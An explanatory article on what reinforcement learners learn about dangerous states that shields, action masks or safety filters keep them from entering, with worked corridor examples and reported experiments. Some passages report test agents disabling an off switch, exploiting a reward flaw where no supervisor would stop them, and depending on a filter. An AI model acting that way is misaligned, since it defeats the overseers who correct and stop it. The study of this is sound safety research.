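# How reinforcement learners generalize about dangerous states they are never allowed to enter

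## What a learner behind a blocker does and does not observe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and self-driving vehicles. An agent with no prior knowledge finds out that an action is bad by taking it and seeing what follows. Mistakes do no harm in a video game, but a single mistake on a road or in an electricity grid can do serious damage, so engineers often add a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions before they take effect.

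An agent whose safeguard has always kept it from going over a cliff has no record of what lies beyond the edge. It still learns some estimate of the value of going there, and if the safeguard fails or somebody switches it off, its estimates determine what it does. Agents sometimes stay safe in this situation, as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) reported in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* after disabling the safeguard. Whether to expect the same elsewhere depends on what the agent's estimate of the cliff is based on.

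### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state*, for instance the position and speed of a car. The agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A rule that assigns actions to states is a *policy*. A good policy earns a high *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counted at a discount:

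$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and distant rewards get more weight as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Many algorithms work through *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Once the estimates are good, acting is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest one. The algorithm called Q-learning starts from a table of arbitrary numbers and corrects one entry after every step. If the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in state $s'$, the correction is

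$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old value towards the new evidence. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, set it to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The first update therefore replaces the starting value completely, and later updates average the evidence so far. A state-action pair that the agent never tries keeps its starting value.

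When $\gamma$ is above 0, the correction depends on a second estimate, the highest Q-value in the next state. Updating one value estimate from another, instead of from the final outcome, is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the agent learn before a run ends, but it also lets an error in one entry spread to others.

Tables work for small problems, but a camera can produce more distinct images than any table could list. Practical systems therefore use a *function approximator*, a model, usually a neural network, whose shared parameters give a value to every state, visited or not. Updating a table changes one entry, whereas updating a network changes parameters that all the values share, so values can shift even for states the agent has never visited. The reassuring theorems about Q-learning mostly concern tables, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists among the field's common pitfalls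 the assumption that they carry over to neural networks.

### What a blocker does

A *blocker* is any mechanism that stops an agent's action before it takes effect. The word comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). A human watched an agent play Atari games for the first four and a half hours of training. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the human sent a safe one to the game instead. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's interventions and replaced the human.

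Other blockers are called shields, action masks or safety filters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) computed a shield before training from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the world. Their shield can sit in front of the agent and give it a list of allowed actions, or behind the agent and correct a bad choice. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) classify methods by what they do to an unsafe action. Replacement swaps it for some safe action, projection swaps it for the nearest safe action, and masking removes it from the available actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a function that maps each state to a set of allowed actions. The shield changes the agent's choice only when that choice falls outside the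 set. A Q-learner then takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

Shielding methods usually require knowledge of the safety-relevant part of the environment's dynamics to guarantee safety, according to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That knowledge goes into the blocker, and nothing in the set-up passes it on to the learner. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as an advantage, since the agent can concentrate on its task "rather than discovering avoidance strategies through trial and error". That is a fair description as long as the blocker stays in place.

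A blocker never lets the agent enter a set of states called the *forbidden region*, so the agent observes nothing of those states. An *entry action* is one that would lead from a permitted state into this region. The agent knows that permitted state well from many visits. Unless a mask has removed the entry action from the available choices, the agent can also propose it as often as it likes and observe what happens when the blocker intervenes.

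The forbidden region is usually larger than the disaster itself. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, so a blocker must also rule out every state from which braking comes too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows in at up to 2 liters per second while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep any new setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add six liters before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it above level 93. The learner never sees the tank overflow, and it also never sees the valve being opened at level 95, even though the tank would not be overflowing at that moment.

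Real blockers also let some dangerous actions through. With a nonzero risk threshold, the shielded agents in *Easy-to-Use Shielding* still committed a small number of violations. The Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained for the game Road Runner still allowed 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005. The learner then gets a few examples of the states the blocker is meant to prevent. The argument below assumes a blocker that lets no dangerous actions through.

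### A corridor with a drop at the end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It can go left, stay, or go right. Entering or staying in a cell from 0 to 3 gives a reward equal to the cell's number. Cell 4 is a fatal drop, and entering it gives a reward of −100 and ends the run. In cell 3, a blocker replaces "right" with "stay". Cell 4 is the whole forbidden region, and "right" in cell 3 is the only entry action.

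Let the discount be 0, and let the learner keep a table and credit each reward to the action that the world carried out (one of several possible bookkeeping rules). When the agent proposes "right" in cell 3, it stays where it is and receives 3, and the 3 goes into the entry for "stay". No update ever touches the entry for "right". After some exploration the row for cell 3 looks like this:

| Action in cell 3 | Table started at 0 | Table started at 5 |
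|---|---|---|
| left | 2 | 2 |
| stay | 3 | 3 |
| right | 0 | 5 |

If the blocker is removed and each agent takes its highest-valued action, the agent whose table started at 0 stays in cell 3, and an observer would think it had learned to avoid the drop. The other agent walks into the drop. Both learned the same correct values for every action they could try, and they differ only in the starting value a programmer set before training. An agent avoids the drop if that value is below 3 and falls if it is above 3.

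Programmers often choose high initial Q-values, such as the 5 used here, because untried actions then look attractive and the agent explores more. Elsewhere in the corridor, an action's inflated value falls once the agent has tried it. The entry action's value never falls, because the blocker overrules the agent whenever it proposes "right", and on the next step the agent proposes "right" again.

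The choice of 0 also matters. If the designer subtracts 5 from every reward as a time penalty, the best action in every cell is the same as before. But "stay" in cell 3 is now worth −2, while the entry for "right", which was never updated, is still 0, so the agent that had seemed to avoid the drop now walks into it.

With a higher discount factor, the value that is never updated also affects the values of other actions. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in cell 3 forever is worth $3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + \dots = 30$. But if the value of "right" in cell 3 starts at 50, the update for "stay" bootstraps from that 50 and settles at $3 + 0.9 \times 50 = 48$. The value of going right from cell 2 also settles at 48. Both values are wrong, even though the agent has taken both actions many times, because they are computed from the initial value of an action it has never taken.

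Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the true optimal values of the world without the blocker, provided that the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. An agent that met this condition would avoid the drop because it had learned the correct value of entering it. A blocker breaks the condition for the entry actions, since they are never carried out. The standard exploration method, which picks a random action a small fraction of the time, does not help because it only randomizes the actions the agent proposes, and the blocker still stops the entry actions.

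Saunders and colleagues note that without prior knowledge, an agent that learns no model of the world will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action or a similar one. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly notes that agents without shields have to take an action before they can record that it may lead somewhere unsafe. The corridor agent that started at 0 is at most a weak counterexample to the first claim, because its only prior knowledge was an initial value that happened to be smaller than 3.

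### The twin world

A learner could not get the right answer from the same experience even with a better algorithm or a longer run. A second corridor shows why. It has the same blocker in cell 3 and differs from the first only in that entering cell 4 gives a reward of +100.

Write $p_t$ for the action that the agent proposes at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the one that the blocker lets through. The probability of any particular training history is a product over its steps:

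$$\prod_t \pi(p_t \mid \text{history so far}) \; B(a_t \mid s_t, p_t) \; T(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $B$ the blocker and $T$ the world. The two worlds differ in a single factor, the $T$ for "right" in cell 3. The blocker gives that action probability zero, so the factor never appears in the product. Every history is therefore exactly as probable in one world as in the other. A learning algorithm turns histories into value estimates, perhaps with some random draws of its own, so it arrives at the same estimates in both. If it avoids cell 4 in the first world it also avoids it in the second, where avoidance throws away 97 points on the very next step. If it enters in the second, it dies in the first.

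The same argument appears in work on *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot explore. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) considers a table of states in which the data cover every state but one. Because the data contain no information about the reward in the missing state, the value of any policy with a nonzero chance of reaching it is not identifiable, meaning that more than one value fits the data equally well. The value of a policy that stays within the covered states is still identifiable. In the corridor, the data establish the value of 3 for "stay" but not how it compares with the value of "right".

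More data of the same kind does not help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) constructs two possible worlds containing a state whose actions the data do not cover. An agent that enters this state may pick a very bad action, so the paper concludes that the agent should avoid it. The paper then shows that an algorithm without a suitable correction may enter the state anyway, even with infinite data. Avoiding the state loses no reward in that example because another route is equally good, but in the twin corridor caution does lose reward.

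In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of provable guarantees, Steier (2026) uses a coefficient to measure how well the data cover the states a target policy would visit. When the coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier does not treat coverage as an obstacle for agents that learn online, because they can collect the data they lack. A blocked agent learns online, but like an offline learner, it cannot collect the data it lacks about the entry action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the offline learner's core task as answering "what if" questions, and what would happen if the blocker were removed is one of these questions.

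A person whose proposals kept failing in cell 3 would infer danger, because nobody would build a blocker in front of a prize. An agent could draw the same conclusion, but it would need a premise about why people build blockers, which the training history does not contain. Even with that premise, the inference can be wrong. Krasowski and colleagues define the verified actions as a subset of the safe ones, so a blocker of their kind may stop harmless actions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but this means only that each blocked action could lead to a violation in some world consistent with the rough model and everything observed so far, which may not be the actual world.

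In a Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues declared it a catastrophe for the paddle to go near the bottom of the screen, and their blocker replaced offending moves with "up". The bottom of the screen is harmless in ordinary Pong. Apart from a penalty for blocked proposals, the agent's experience would have been the same whether the zone was lethal or not.

### Where avoidance can come from

If an agent avoids a region it has never visited, something other than its record of the permitted states must be the cause. This could be its starting values or, with a function approximator, generalization, which does not necessarily favor safety. For example, going right from cells 0, 1 and 2 gives rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through those values predicts 4 for going right from cell 3, which is more than the 3 for staying, so the agent enters the drop. If the rewards had fallen towards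 the drop, a straight-line fit would have kept the agent out.

A designer can also use a pessimistic algorithm that lowers its estimates wherever data are missing. The estimate for "right" then falls below 3, and the agent stays in cell 3 in both the first world and its twin.

None of these distinguishes the two corridors. Labels and penalties can, because they add information from outside the agent's experience. Someone who knows about the drop marks the proposal "right" as bad, or supplies examples to train a separate predictor of danger. Imagined data can also add this information, if the agent practices falling in a simulator or receives a description of the fall. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent with a good model of the world might work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid certain compounds that no human has ever been exposed to.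 But chemists have a lot of evidence about related substances. A model fitted only to cells 0 to 3 would be the same in both corridors, and its prediction for cell 4 would depend on its starting values and how it generalizes.

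## How a blocked action enters the learning update

When the corridor agent proposes "right" in cell 3, the blocker carries out "stay" and the agent receives a reward of 3. So far the learner has credited that reward to "stay". A programmer could instead credit it to "right", penalize the agent for the attempt, or remove "right" from the available actions. The Q-value of "right" depends on this choice, and the agent acts on that value once the blocker is gone.

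Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording an intervention. *Safe action* recording stores the executed action with its reward. *Naive* recording stores the proposed action with the reward from the executed action. *Adaption penalty* recording does the same but adds a penalty. *Both* stores two experiences for each intervention, one for the proposed action with the penalty and one for the executed action. Of the 21 general-purpose methods they compare, nine use naive recording, six use a penalty and only two use safe action recording.

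In the corridor, "right" in cell 3 ends up with these values after long training:

| Recording scheme | "right" at $\gamma = 0$ | "right" at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action only | starting value | starting value |
| Proposal, with the outcome of "stay" | 3 | 30 |
| Proposal, with the outcome of "left" | 2 | 29 |
| Proposal, with −10 instead of the reward | −10 | 17 |
| Proposal, with −10 added to the reward | −7 | 20 |
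| Action mask | starting value | starting value |

For comparison, "stay" is worth 3 at a discount of 0 and 30 at 0.9. The true value of going right is −100 at both discounts.

### Crediting the executed action

Safe action recording is accurate because every stored action had the stored consequence. Its weakness is that "right" keeps its starting value.

The scheme also suits only some algorithms. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its own policy did not choose. An *on-policy* algorithm assumes its data come from its current policy, and a blocker's substitutions violate that assumption. For off-policy learners, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) suggests treating the filter as an expert and storing the filter's action. But in cell 3 that action is always "stay", so the learner still gets no data on "right".

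The same gap appears when actions are continuous quantities, such as a motor's thrust. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) points out that a *critic*, a network that estimates Q-values, learns no meaningful estimates for unsafe actions if training evaluates it only on safe ones.

### Crediting the proposal

With naive recording, "right" in cell 3 earns 3 every time and ties with "stay". That value is correct while the blocker is present, because proposing "right" leaves the agent where it is. Once the blocker is removed, the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the first of the tied actions, the agent survives when the programmer happened to list "stay" before "right".

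What the agent learns also depends on which action replaces the blocked one. Krasowski and colleagues describe blockers that substitute a random safe action and others that hand over to a failsafe controller. If the failsafe in cell 3 steps back to cell 2, "right" earns 2. If the blocker chooses randomly between "left" and "stay", "right" averages 2.5. Both are less than the 3 earned by "stay". These agents would therefore stay in cell 3 if the blocker were removed, but only because being overruled had earned them slightly less reward. At a discount of 0.9, stepping back once lowers the return from 30 to 29.

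With exact values, naive recording can never place an entry action above the best permitted action, because the entry action's value is always that of some permitted action or an average of several. The danger is that the two can tie, and a blocker that substitutes the nearest safe action produces such ties systematically. If the safe limit on a motor's thrust is 5, for example, proposals of 6, 8 and 20 all become 5 and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing* and prove that every unsafe action the blocker maps to a given boundary action has exactly the same Q-value as that boundary action.

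Many algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy by following the critic's slope uphill. Beyond the limit, a perfect critic is flat in the outward direction, so if the limit is 5, a policy that proposes 8 gets no signal to return to it. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this for one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor drone. Without a safeguard, 50 policy updates led to the best action, which was safe. With the safeguard counted as part of the environment, the policy's proposals never reached the safe set. The filter corrected each proposal, which hid the failure. Markgraf and colleagues add that an imperfect critic may ease the problem, since it may not be flat beyond the limit.

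### Fining the attempt

A penalty lets the agent learn to rank a blocked action below the alternatives. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid with lava pits that carry a reward of −200. When the agent tries to step into a pit, a human blocks the action, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or less. The agent receives no signal that anyone intervened, so its experience is the same as if the pit were a wall that gave this penalty on contact.

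If a fine of 10 replaces the reward, "right" in the corridor is worth −10. Krasowski and colleagues instead add the fine to the replacement action's reward, which gives $3 - 10 = -7$. In both cases the agent stays in cell 3 when the blocker is removed, regardless of the starting value or tie-breaking rule.

The penalty for a blocked action need not match the harm the action would have caused. At a discount of 0.9, "right" is worth $-10 + 0.9 \times 30 = 17$, because the penalized agent survives and goes on collecting reward. Its table therefore rates the attempt 13 points below staying, when the real difference is 130. The agent can still choose correctly between these two actions, because their order is correct, but the 13-point gap doesn't reflect how bad the drop is.

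For continuous actions, a common penalty is the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by a constant $w$. If the limit is 5, a proposed thrust of 6 is penalized by $w$ and a thrust of 8 by $9w$. Proposals above the limit would otherwise all earn the same reward, so the penalty gives the learner a gradient back toward the limit. Markgraf and colleagues note that it also changes the agent's objective, which becomes task reward minus expected future penalties.

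The penalty for a blocked action gives the learner knowledge from whoever decides when to block. Abel and colleagues work out how accurate that knowledge must be. Suppose a person has an estimate of every action's true value, off by at most $\beta$, and blocks any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest one. The best action's estimate can be at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's at most $\beta$ too high, so the person never blocks the best action. Any action the person allows is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best.

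At a discount of 0, going over the drop is 103 points worse than staying, so the person is certain to block it if the estimates are within 25 points of the truth. In the twin corridor, where cell 4 gives a reward of +100, the same rule allows "right". The two worlds now produce different training histories because the person treats them differently. A penalty from an overcautious blocker would teach the agent just as effectively to avoid something harmless.

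### Masking the action

Masking is current practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, passes its shield to the agent as a mask at every training step. Because the agent can never propose a masked action, naive and safe action recording are equivalent.

In Q-learning with a mask, Krasowski and colleagues also restrict the maximum in the update to permitted actions. This keeps an inflated starting value from spreading. If "right" starts at 50 and the discount is 0.9, "stay" settles at its correct value of 30 instead of 48. But the entry for "right" is still 50, so the agent goes over the edge as soon as somebody removes the mask.

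Many agents do not choose by Q-values at all. In a *policy-gradient* method, a network gives each action a score $l_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

After a run, the algorithm changes the scores so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. For a return of +1, the score of the chosen action $a$ rises in proportion to $1 - \pi(a)$, and the score of every other action $b$ falls in proportion to $\pi(b)$.

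Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with one decision and four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$. Every action earns +1 and every score starts at 1.0, so each probability is 0.25. If the agent draws $a_0$, the gradient (the direction and relative size of the change in the four scores) is

$$[\,0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25\,].$$

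Now let a mask rule out $a_2$. The program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as $-10^8$, before applying the softmax. The other three actions get probabilities of 0.33, and drawing $a_0$ gives

$$[\,0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33\,].$$

The third entry is zero because the constant replaces the network's own score for $a_2$. Changing that score would not affect the probabilities, so the algorithm gets no gradient for it.

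With a step size of 1, the update changes the scores to 1.67, 0.67, 1.00 and 0.67. Without the mask, the agent would then pick $a_0$ with probability 0.44, $a_2$ with probability 0.23, and $a_1$ and $a_3$ with probability 0.16 each. The forbidden action $a_2$, which the agent has never tried, is now more likely than the permitted actions $a_1$ and $a_3$, because rewarding $a_0$ lowered their scores while the mask kept the score of $a_2$ unchanged.

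Huang and Ontañón also describe a variant that samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. The score of $a_2$ then falls by 0.25 along with the others. This drop follows from the sign of the reward, although it looks like learned avoidance. With a reward of −1, every change reverses and the forbidden action's score rises. In algorithms that first subtract the average return for that state, the increases and decreases in its score would cancel on average.

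The gradient is zero with respect to the masked action's score in the state where the mask applies. However, the network computes that score from weights it also uses in other states. In the corridor, "right" is a good move in cells 0, 1 and 2, and training on those cells can raise its score in cell 3, even though it is masked there.

### Learning as if nobody intervened

Langlois and Everitt describe interventions of all these kinds with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It is an ordinary decision process plus a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that the world carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. For the corridor,

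$$P_A(\text{right} \mid \pi, 3) = 0, \qquad P_A(\text{stay} \mid \pi, 3) = \pi(\text{stay} \mid 3) + \pi(\text{right} \mid 3).$$

The function depends on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before deciding whether to let it act.

The framework generalizes *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for fetching to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which is not what its designers wanted. Orseau and Armstrong looked for algorithms that learn as though no interruption would ever happen again. Such an agent also has no incentive to disable its off button.

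Q-learning has this property. It aims at values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

and $P_A$ appears nowhere in the equation. The solution is therefore the same for every possible blocker, and for the entry action it is the true −100. Q-learning is only sure to reach this solution, however, if the agent executes every action infinitely often, so the convergence theorem promises a correct value for the drop only to an agent that keeps falling into it.

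Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that interrupting an agent with probability one in some situations can prevent convergence, so they keep the probability below one and let it approach one over time. Under one of their schedules, on the $n$th visit to a state the agent explores with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, and an interruption fails to happen with the same probability. With three actions, the probability that the agent randomly chooses "right" in cell 3 and is not interrupted is $1/(3n)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so an agent that restarts after every fall goes over the edge infinitely often, but only about five times in the first million visits. That may be acceptable for a robot whose interruptions merely save time, but one of the paper's examples of when to interrupt is a robot on the verge of a cliff.

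Sarsa, another classic algorithm, bootstraps from the value of the agent's next action instead of the maximum over all actions. When a blocker intervenes, *virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the agent's own policy, while *empirical Sarsa* uses the action actually carried out. Suppose again that "right" in cell 3 starts at 50 and the discount is 0.9. A greedy virtual Sarsa agent uses "right" as the next action, so it values "stay" at 48, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses "stay", the action that actually follows, and arrives at the correct value of 30.

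Neither algorithm updates the value of 50. In Langlois and Everitt's analysis, empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions at future steps but ignores them when choosing the current action, so it still proposes "right" in cell 3. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning, under the same requirement that the agent execute every action in every state infinitely often.

A third approach maximizes reward directly, without estimating values. Evolution strategies, for example, try out variants of a whole policy and favor those with the highest total reward. The resulting policy is suited to the world with the blocker in it. In the corridor, a policy that proposes "right" in cell 3 gets exactly as much reward as one that proposes "stay", so selection favors neither. This is the same tie that naive recording produces, except that it is between whole policies.

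Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms on a task with a supervisor. The agent chose between a simulation and reality, and in each it could do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chose reality, the supervisor first checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a penalty of 3.

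The results were the same in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody would stop it. The evolution strategy did the task without exploiting the flaw when it was in the simulation, but exploited it in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

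Ignoring interventions can also be a disadvantage. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment replaced many of its actions with random ones. Q-learning drank the whisky because it valued its later actions as if it would still control them. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did not drink, but in a separate test both disabled their off switch, which Q-learning left alone. Langlois and Everitt propose choosing case by case which action to record. If the designer records the proposed action, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns not to drink.

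### Optimal with the filter on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal blocker does not hold back an agent's performance, although designers often worry that blockers will. The proof starts from the largest set of states in which an agent can stay forever without failing. A *perfect* filter allows any action that is certain to keep the agent in that set and replaces any other action with one that is. The corridor's blocker meets this definition.

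Under naive recording, the agent learns in a *filtered* world, where the reward for proposing an action is the reward for whatever action the filter carries out. Oh and colleagues prove that the agent never leaves the safe set during training, whichever algorithm it uses. They also prove that any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems with discounting and bounded rewards converges here too. Finally, if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in the filtered world, running it through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

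The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one. The returns achievable with the filter are therefore exactly those that safe policies can achieve without it, so the best safe return is the same in both cases. In the accompanying experiments, a simulated car with a filter that looked ahead along its path committed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Its final return matched or exceeded that of a standard agent trained without a filter.

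The proof concerns the actions that come out of the filter, and many policies can produce the same ones. In the corridor, with a discount of 0.9, one agent might propose "stay" in cell 3 and another "right". With the filter, both earn 30 from there, both are optimal, and the theorem applies to both. Without it, the first still earns 30 and the second gets −100. Training with the filter does not favor the first agent, so a proof that training succeeded does not show which of the two it produced.

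Oh and colleagues make no claim about an unfiltered policy, and they advise deploying the policy with the filter it was trained with. In one of their tasks, the policy may still need the filter because the car earns more reward by driving fast near the edge of a circle inside a square wall. They note that pursuing this reward without a filter makes hitting the wall more likely. *Safety Filtering While Training* also warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it.

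## What agents did when the blocker was removed

While a blocker is on, an agent that would avoid a dangerous action by itself looks the same as one that relies on being stopped. To tell them apart, someone has to switch the blocker off and watch. Several research groups have done this in games and simulators, where an accident does no real harm.

The experiments block both dangerous actions, such as steering into a wall, and pointless ones, such as giving an order to an empty square of the map, which only wastes a turn. Masks in strategy games mostly block pointless actions, so a poor score after such a mask is removed is little evidence of whether an agent would walk off a cliff. This section starts with the experiments that involve in-game dangers.

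### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) used a two-player version of the game Snake. The snakes move through a network of corridors, and each can win by eating all the apples of its own color first or by cutting its opponent off. At every crossing, the shield calculates each corridor's risk of leading to a collision within the next few steps and blocks those whose risk exceeds a threshold.

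The researchers trained four deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps each. The rewards of 100 points for a win, 10 for an apple and −100 for a loss encouraged reckless play. One agent had no shield and learned about collisions from experience. Another trained with a strict shield, which had a risk threshold of 1%. The other two had what the paper calls *informed* shields, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action. One of these used the 1% threshold and the other a lenient 50%. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

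| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Shield (1%) | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Shield (1%) and penalty | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Shield (50%) and penalty | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed nearly equally, and none of them lost a game through a collision. When the shield was removed, the agent that had trained without one won 43 fewer games, while the agent that had always had one won 208 fewer. The penalties for blocked actions accounted for 78 of the 172 wins separating these two agents at the strict threshold, and for 43 wins at the lenient one.

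Collisions followed the same pattern. Every 10,000 training steps, Könighofer and colleagues paused training and ran 1,000 games with no shield. The agent trained without a shield had the fewest collisions. They repeated the comparison with a more cautious agent, which earned points mainly from apples and had no incentive to cut off its opponent. Penalties from the strict shield considerably reduced this agent's collisions, but penalties from the lenient shield made little difference.

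The agent that performed best without the shield had learned by colliding, and its 870 wins depended on all the crashes in its training run. Those crashes are acceptable in Snake, but the result doesn't help an engineer who added the shield because crashes were unacceptable.

Agents learned less from a penalty of −100 per blocked action than from a penalty of −100 per lost game, and the reason is less obvious. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the shield's penalty is harder to connect with the danger because it falls on an action that *could* lead to a collision some steps later, whereas an unshielded agent also loses points for the move that causes the crash. Where the penalties occur may also matter. A shielded snake gets them only in positions that the shield lets it reach. Without the shield, its first mistake can put it in a position it has never seen, such as a corridor that the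 opponent is about to close, where it has had no penalties to learn from.

Chance typically shifts win counts like these by about 15 in 1,000 games, so the differences between these four policies are real. But each row of the table describes one trained policy, and a second training run might have produced a better or worse one.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents come to depend on a blocker. *Run time assurance* is the aerospace term for a blocker that monitors a controller and corrects its unsafe commands. The researchers trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each set-up, to compare four such blockers and two learning algorithms, one on-policy and one off-policy. They also varied whether a correction brought a penalty and whether the learner found out which action the blocker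 had substituted. They then ran each final policy 100 times, in environments with and without the blocker. They concluded that training in this way "always runs the risk of forming dependence".

Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to distrust single comparisons in this field. When they tried to replicate published results using the original code, they found that some studies had given the safe method easier starting positions or better tuning than the method it was compared with. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

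### A reward for keeping clear of obstacles

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a penalty than the Snake experiment did. In its main test, a simulated robot has to cross a square room to a goal. The positions of the robot, goal and obstacles are random in every run.

The blocker is a *control barrier function*, a formula $h(q)$ that gives the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle or wall when the robot is at position $q$. It is positive in safe positions and negative inside an obstacle. The filter accepts a proposed velocity $v$ only if

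$$\nabla h(q)^\top v \;\geq\; -\alpha\, h(q).$$

The left side is the rate at which the distance grows, so the rule limits how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. The limit shrinks as the robot gets closer. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a robot one meter away may approach at up to 2 meters per second, and a robot ten centimeters away at up to 0.2. If a proposed action would exceed the limit, the filter changes it just enough to comply.

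Yang and colleagues also add a safety reward, based on the velocity the robot proposed and the safe velocity $v_{\text{safe}}$ that the filter carried out:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \min\!\left(\nabla h(q)^\top v + \alpha\, h(q),\; 0\right) + \left(e^{-\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1\right).$$

The two terms penalize the agent by degree for attempting actions that the filter has to correct. Both are zero when the filter has nothing to correct. The first grows more negative the further the proposal exceeds the speed limit. The second depends on how much the filter had to change the proposal, and it never falls below −1.

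They trained agents with the filter, the safety reward, both, or neither. The table shows the share of 1,000 random rooms in which each agent succeeded.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent that had never had any protection. The unprotected agent lost a point whenever it hit something during training, so it had at least some experience of collisions, which the filter had prevented for the other agent. During training, the filtered agent would have done well by driving straight at the goal and letting the filter steer it around obstacles, but this strategy would no longer have worked without the filter.

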